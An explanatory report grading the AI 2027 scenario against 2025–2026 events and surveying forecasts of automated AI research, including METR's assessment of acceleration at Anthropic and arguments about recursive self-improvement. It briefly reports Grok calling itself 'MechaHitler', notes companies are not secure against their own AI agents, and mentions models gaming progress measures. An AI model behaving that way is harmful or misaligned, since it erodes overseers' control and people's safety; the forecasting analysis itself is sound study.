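AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed depicted in *AI 2027*, according to its authors' own grading, which put the pace at between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The leading companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario, but China's government hasn't brought its AI companies together the way it does in the mid-2026 chapter. Several of the grades are uncertain, and the average changes considerably depending on which predictions are included.

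### How a prediction becomes a multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a simple method. Forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait a while, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, and stretch or shrink the remaining dates to match. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

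In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published that April, and it reached $500 billion in October. Counting from the start of April to the end of the month when the valuation reached $500 billion, the rise takes three months in the scenario and took seven in reality, so the multiplier is 3/7, or 0.43. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the actual grade as 44%. Counting to the start of each month instead gives 2/6, or 0.33, so the result depends on how the months are counted even in this simple case.

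That calculation only works once actual performance has reached the predicted level. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. One could grade the forecast by the share of the predicted gain that occurred, which is 2.5 points out of 13, or 0.19. But the 72% appears to be o3's result from five attempts at each task. If so, the true gain was larger and the grade is too low.

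The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions and stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out the much-improved coding agents of early 2026, though the graders doubted that including them would have changed much. They sorted the predictions into categories, averaged within each category, and then averaged across categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians.

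### From a multiplier to a date

In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027. It begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends after 33. At 65% of the depicted pace, those 21 months become 21 / 0.65, or 32.3 months, which leads to December 2027. The 33 months become 50.8, which leads to late June 2029. AI Futures Project accordingly gives a range from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same sum for other multipliers gives these dates:

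| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as depicted) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

In February the authors thought even the last row was too early, because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Adding that slowdown to the AI Futures Model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design, which would make the end date earlier.

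A single multiplier is weak here because it stretches the takeoff from 12 months to about 18 using evidence that isn't about takeoffs. Whether a company matches the scenario's trend lines through 2026 or lags behind them, AI could then speed up the company's own development work a little or a lot. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a huge jump, and that the first doesn't imply the second.

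The blog's view was that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier make similar predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this went too far, since there should be plenty of earlier evidence if people interpret it carefully, and the blog softened the sentence. But in February, AI Futures Project had guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

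Kokotajlo gives the multiplier little weight in his forecast. In August he took 75% as the best single figure, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone around December 2026, a little before the superhuman coder of March 2027. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, this calculation moved his forecast by one month, and the rest of the forecast came from the project's mathematical model.

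### What ran ahead and what fell behind

The authors have published three overall figures: about 65% in February 2026, about 75% in a note added in July, and 70% to 90% in August. These are some of the individual grades behind the first:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn | about 1.16 |
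| Leading company's valuation | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central path from the timelines model | | slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph published with the scenario | | behind | 0.66 |
| AI's speed-up of research, end of 2025 | well above the April level | about the level assumed for April | 0.17 |

The revenue multiplier is calculated from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation averaged 80%. Compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run.

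There are two time-horizon grades because a programming error made the published graph rise too fast. Progress in METR's results was a third too slow compared with that graph, but on schedule compared with a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The second comparison is a better test of the intended forecast, but it uses a path that readers in April 2025 never saw. If the prediction had used the authors' newer model, the grade would have fallen between the two.

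Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. The scenario predicted that companies would advertise agents that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them much. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract users. AI 2027 also predicted that specialised coding agents would matter more than these general assistants. By September, Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. In April 2026, AI Futures Project said that coding agents had since improved faster than it expected. The scenario was less accurate about competition between companies. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the real gap between the top American companies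 is two months or less.

The scenario's early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, also held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", did not. In it, China begins to nationalise its AI research around DeepCent, which gets a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In August the authors wrote that they would probably have heard by then if anything like this had happened. They still found it reasonable that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, as in the story, and that its best models are about six months behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a gap of only four months, but that would mean a Chinese company already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which the authors doubted.

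The scenario was also wrong about security. In it, OpenBrain has reached "SL3" by mid-2026, a level on a scale devised by the think tank RAND that means protection against leading criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors didn't think Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the label, because neither company is yet secure against its own AI agents. They allowed that the companies may be doing better at the narrower task of preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

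The largest error in August was in public salience, meaning how much attention people pay to AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no progress, but they suspected it was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. One reader answered that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so a survey is more trustworthy than their impression. One of the authors largely agreed, and also relayed the point that public attention doesn't change how fast AI advances, so this item perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace at all. Without it, the August grade would have been higher.

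### The figures for the end of 2026

In the scenario, the leading company ends 2026 with $55 billion in annualised revenue. The scenario's chart shows $35 billion for 2026, which is the total for the year. The two figures are consistent, because revenue that climbs smoothly from an annualised $18 billion to $55 billion over the year totals about $33 billion.

The real companies reached that revenue early. Epoch AI estimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August, so the larger of the two must have had at least $52.5 billion, and probably had well over that. At the start of the year, OpenAI accounted for about $20 billion of the pair's $30 billion, and Anthropic for the other $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown about sevenfold by the end of July, to roughly $70 billion. That was five months ahead of the date in the story, though Anthropic's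 way of counting cloud sales accounts for part of the lead.

Valuations have also nearly caught up with the scenario, which had the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. That spring OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, the press reported that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, and private trades in each company's shares implied a little over $1 trillion. Lifland therefore considered valuations about on trend. The scenario team's February summary gives a figure of $2.5 trillion for 2026, though a few months later Lifland read the scenario's December figure as $3 trillion. A reader on Second Thoughts who distrusted private trading expected about $2 trillion by the end of December, which Lifland thought reasonable. If the scenario's valuation rises smoothly from $1 trillion in April to $2.5 trillion in December, it passes $2 trillion in about October,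 so the reader's forecast would mean a multiplier of roughly 0.85.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Second Thoughts about how much the revenue should count. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world, and Lifland added that anecdotes about businesses struggling to adopt AI deserve little weight in comparison. Second Thoughts replied that the revenue is enormous for such a young technology but still small for systems as capable as their benchmark scores imply. Both sides can be right, because revenue ahead of schedule is good evidence that customers find the models useful but weaker evidence that the models can do a researcher's job.

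The time horizon will probably end the year far behind schedule. On the model path that was on schedule in 2025, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. (A path that the authors drew by hand for their newer model reaches about a year.) METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, so reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings in about eight months, or one every six weeks. METR's tasks are too short to rule this out for the stronger models that followed, but nothing in its June judgement of Claude Mythos 5 suggests such a jump. The path looked on time a year ago because it is fairly flat at first and steep later.

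### How much depends on the graders

*AI 2027* was graded by the same people who wrote its predictions, and they also chose the measures and the weights. They put every number in a public spreadsheet, and a grade of 65% doesn't suggest that they were determined to flatter themselves. But each of their choices affects the result, and the effects are large enough to matter for a forecast about 2027.

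Weighting is the easiest to check. Without categories, the 15 grades have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so a direct average gives compute nearly half the weight. AI Futures Project preferred categories because it is less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and using categories also gives the less flattering number. Still, the same 15 grades support a takeoff beginning in April 2028 (at 58%) or in May 2027 (at 84%), almost a year earlier.

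The low figure of 17% for research uplift reflects a change in the forecasters' estimate of where uplift started. They published before METR reported its experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. They later lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, but graded progress against the original estimate. Second Thoughts, which called research uplift the most important component of the whole scenario, at first took the figure to mean that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

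Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI made research 10% faster, and predicted 28% by December. They now think the true figures were 0% in April and 13% in December. Measured from the original starting point, uplift rose by 3 points out of a predicted 18, or 17%. Measured from the revised one, it rose by 13 points out of 18, or 72%. Kokotajlo replied to the blog that the line climbs at nearly the predicted rate but starts lower. The forecast did get the level wrong, and the lower level delays the date at which AI research becomes self-reinforcing, but this isn't evidence that progress was six times slower than predicted.

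Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both numbers are based on educated guesses. Later evidence has reversed the comparison. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the AI-driven acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario.

The August grading dropped predictions whose dates had passed, namely the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the compute figures for late 2025, and described them only as old. It also graded public and internal uplift separately, instead of using one estimate for both as before, and left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data. Removing the old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the grading a poor record of past accuracy, because SWE-bench Verified was among the worst misses. For example, if six categories average 65% and one of them scores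 20%, dropping that one raises the average to 74%. Some of the rise between February and August may therefore come from the changed list, though not all of it, because revenue and valuations did speed up in between.

The written predictions leave graders the most room to be generous. In AI 2027, Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists make biological weapons. AI Futures Project judged this prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models into a higher risk category. A reader commenting on the grading pointed out that the companies' statements were precautionary. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The evidence was also mostly about helping novices, and mostly with work at a computer rather than in a laboratory.

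Another reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly right when the authors' graph gave it an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, far beyond any real model. The authors could reply that this was the faulty graph, but they could not claim that Agent-1 exists. A third complaint was that OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself for months in the story, while in early 2026 customers seemed to get new coding agents within about a month. One author agreed, and had forgotten to mention this difference in the grading.

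Some of the other predictions were too easy to earn much credit. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a written document by late 2025 describing how its model should behave, but the authors acknowledge that leading companies already had such documents when the scenario came out. They made a much riskier prediction that there would be no more incidents as bad as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user had provoked the AI. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked only some of this behavior, and the authors left open whether the prediction had failed.

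### Outside checks

People unconnected with the project have reached broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for the middle of that year were mostly correct and that events were running about one month behind. Since only five months had passed, a one-month delay means events were moving at about 80% of the predicted pace, compared with the 65% estimate. At that pace, the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

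A more systematic check is an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario, which someone who works on AI in Hamburg has kept since soon after it came out. AI agents gather the evidence, weekly by now, and the owner approves every change of status. These were the totals in spring 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
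| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker owner's main finding is that risks have arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The clearest case is hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. The owner matches this to Agent-2 in early 2027 and counts it as about a year early, though April 2026 to January 2027 is closer to nine months. Friction between AI companies and the Pentagon also came sooner than in the scenario, while benchmark scores and the growth of training runs were mostly behind it.

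The pattern is less strange than it sounds, because finding software flaws is itself an advanced capability. A few older measures ran late, including a benchmark whose scores had little room left to rise. It is also hard to infer a speed from the totals. The owner writes that most capability predictions are running behind, yet only four of the 53 have that status, so many of the late ones must be listed under "emerging" or another status. The count also gives equal weight to an obvious next step and an upheaval in Chinese politics.

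Both the tracker and the authors' own grading found the written predictions more accurate than the numerical ones. Even a mediocre forecast should show this pattern, because a sentence such as "the agents are impressive but unreliable" can come true in more ways, and over a longer period, than a prediction of an 85% score by mid-2025.

### Two older scenarios

*AI 2027* has two well-known predecessors that are now old enough to check. Kokotajlo published the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before joining OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten considers it so accurate that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say it got many things wrong. The best-known correct predictions they list include chain-of-thought reasoning, spending more computing power on each answer, and training runs costing $100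 million. These predictions appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario predicted two events too late, whereas the errors in *AI 2027* were in the other direction. He had expected US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beats people at *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, about 15 months after August 2021 instead of roughly 35 and 45, which would be pace multipliers of 2.3 and 3. A third prediction, a surge of effective AI propaganda, hasn't come true. Because Kokotajlo's errors have gone in both directions, there is no fixed correction to apply to the next scenario.

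The success of the 2021 post is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many people wrote down guesses about AI in those years and this one became famous for turning out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it had a large audience from the first day, so people would remember it even if it turned out wrong.

The second predecessor is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. It extended trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A forum post from mid-2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, gives these verdicts:

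| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | on track |
| Investment in data centres | exceeded |
| Open-source models will struggle to compete | wrong |
| AI revenue of about $100bn a year | behind |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | pending |

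Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about what companies would spend and build, which companies announce years in advance. His essay is famous for its claims about what that investment would produce. In mid-2026, the scorecard's author found agents strong at coding but saw no demonstration of an AI carrying out research from start to finish on its own.

Graders disagree even about revenue. Aschenbrenner forecast that a single large technology company would reach $100 billion around the middle of 2026. An evaluation by Harris in March 2026 put the most generous total at about $60 billion. The scorecard cites spring reports of a little over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to $20 billion for Anthropic, or about $45 billion together, and calls the forecast meaningfully behind on either count. By August the two companies' combined revenue had passed $100 billion, but neither had reached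 that level alone. The forecast was therefore a near miss if one combines their revenue, but off by a third or more if one counts a single company.

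## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI could replace a leading company's researchers before 2029. In November, the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic.

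### Three milestones

The first of the project's three milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which the company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.

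An Automated Coder can build whatever researchers ask for, but people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes those decisions too. The test for this milestone compares the AI with people working without any AI, so a company could reach it while its human researchers still contributed something. The forecasters expect TED-AI to follow fairly quickly, because the automated researchers could work on whatever skills AI still lacked.

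### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

These are the median dates for the Automated Coder from the two people who have forecast it throughout:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the version of the model behind *AI 2027* with one whose forecast dates were about three to five years later.

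In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and those for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automation was near. If nobody at those companies had expected automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

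In August the project described its forecasts as only slightly earlier. The ranges in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* were still very wide, and they included a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

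The three gave nearly the same earliest dates for an Automated Coder, but their latest dates differed by decades. Lifland again allowed for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Halstead pointed to preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Those results were an early hint that the second milestone might come soon after the first.

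### Extrapolating coding uplift

The August update also introduced a simpler way to forecast the Automated Coder, using coding uplift at the leading companies instead of the time horizon. The time horizon was hard to use as a guide because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The model tracks uplift minus 1, which is the gain from using AI, and assumes that this gain doubles at a constant rate. If U is today's uplift, V the uplift of an Automated Coder and D the doubling time in months, then

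months to wait = D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows what happens when one input changes:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to wait | Automated Coder |
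|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, delays the date by less than four months. The date depends much more on the doubling time and the present uplift, both of which are hard to measure.

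Estimates of the current uplift from AI ranged from almost nothing to fourfold. A METR trial published in February 2026 found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers had left some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. The average estimate in an April survey of Anthropic staff was a fourfold uplift. Kokotajlo's estimate of twofold is a compromise between the METR and Anthropic results.

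The doubling time comes mostly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of that growth reflected one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months out of respect for Lifland and for Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

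Employees may well exaggerate the gain, but exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't affect the estimated doubling time. If staff always report three times the true gain, a twelvefold rise in the reports still means a twelvefold rise in the gain. The estimate would be wrong only if the exaggeration grew, which could happen at a company where enthusiasm for AI is growing.

The full model can also work from time horizons or from company revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as some reason for confidence. But the same person guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be.

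### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

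The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the earlier period came after the first reasoning models, so the earlier rate was not slow.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's scores in the earlier period may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

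Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, a judgement based partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that it wasn't unanimous.

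METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

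The public record alone would not have shown all this. Up to June 2026, the top score on the public Epoch index was rising slightly more slowly than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer holds once the scores of unreleased models are included, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

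### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers.

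That explanation is plausible, since a list of what limits Anthropic's research would be valuable to OpenAI or Google. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, notes that the reasons for the estimate were redacted. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even the withheld evidence was inconclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

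METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

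Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI is dramatically accelerating progress, which gave the company less reason than usual to want a high estimate. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

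METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

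### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. *AI 2027* assumed that algorithms used to account for half of progress. In that case, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Redwood Research guesses that they accounted for two thirds, which means they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range from 2 to 3.

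In the second step, Cotra treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic can't hire fast enough to make up for this, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months at that pace, but this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

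A tenfold uplift means that each researcher could think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

METR's figure is hard to reconcile with the August forecasts. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at 2, and coding is the part of research that AI helps most. Either his estimate was much too low or METR's is too high. In the simple uplift model, an uplift of 5 in November 2026 leads to an Automated Coder in October 2027, and an uplift of 10 leads to one in April 2027.

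### From METR's estimate to a researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts five days after METR's report. They estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72 times what it was.

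This result is uncertain because METR's estimate is uncertain. The same calculation would give 1.24 if the true acceleration were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3. The lower result is within the range that Greenblatt had expected for this year, a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

The team estimates that an acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although its August grading had put events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The size of the lead depends on how one converts the scenario's numbers into overall speed-ups. The scenario's fictional company improves algorithms twice as fast in late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. If algorithms account for half of progress, the overall speed-ups are 1.5 and 2. The scenario would then pass 1.7 around the end of December, and reality would be only a month or two ahead.

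In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. To take METR's estimate into account, the team kept only the simulations that matched an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 in that month, then looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them.

The median was February 2027. In a typical remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026 and then sped up its own development. The team then also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates, because most simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and had climbed faster.

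If fewer than 4% of simulations reach 1.7, this method keeps fewer than 400 of every 10,000, all with extreme inputs. Forecasters can use them to see what to expect if the model is right and its inputs were wrong. If the model itself is wrong, these simulations may match November's number for the wrong reasons and predict February poorly. The team explored several explanations for its error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

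They therefore also tried simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
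| A toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought | some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The first row has two dates because only one accounts for uncertainty in the inputs. In the fourth row, the later date is based on taking the self-reports as accurate, and the earlier one on assuming that meaningful automation began only in the past year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if AI can keep improving itself without more hardware.

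Most of these six methods leave out the speedup from further automation, which is a reason to expect earlier dates. Most also depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent evidence, and errors in those sources would affect nearly the whole table. The team's final forecast is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Its members give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

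### Surveys and lines of code

The forecasts for 2027 rely on evidence from one company. Anthropic may be unusually good at using AI for its own research, or may have had a lucky year. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with either explanation, but it excludes other companies' unreleased models and so may miss a recent acceleration. The forecast is about when the first Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, so only one company has to build one, but Anthropic's results don't show that whatever sped it up will continue.

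Self-reported uplift is the weakest part of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to define the speed-up precisely and state its own view of it, and suggested that a third party conduct the interviews. METR's assessment did part of this six months later, and its benchmark figures don't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity.

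Code counts are hard to interpret, even though they look more objective. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its code output had grown eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half on work needed to make that code useful, then speeding up only the coding could at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work limits output less than this example assumes, or that much of the extra code has little value.

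Kwa finds two situations consistent with the same eightfold rise. In one, AI made coding at least 23 times as fast, but researchers spent most of the time saved on other things because extra code was of little use to them. In the other, AI made coding only moderately faster, but extra code was very valuable. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a third possibility from experience, saying their team can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

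### Compute, data and judgement

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, so it can't inform public debate.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10% to 20%. In this scenario, a company has a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from outside, but its AIs use them so efficiently to build better AIs that it makes something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doubts that this feedback loop can last long with limited resources, and thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify a higher probability.

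METR's figures are compatible with this view. They are evidence that AI speeds up research today, at a company whose supply of compute is still growing quickly. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one easier overall, even as easy ideas run out. That happened in only a minority of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations.

Another objection is that AI may take over the engineering without supplying the ideas. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at running experiments across large numbers of chips. Lambert expects this to make it far easier to try things out, but not to produce dramatically different models. On this account, researchers inside the companies see the engineering accelerate and assume that everything else will follow.

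The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research will go the same way as mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI went from weak to extraordinary very quickly. One critic objected that research is harder to check than a proof, because someone must first define a measure of progress that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research already has such measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

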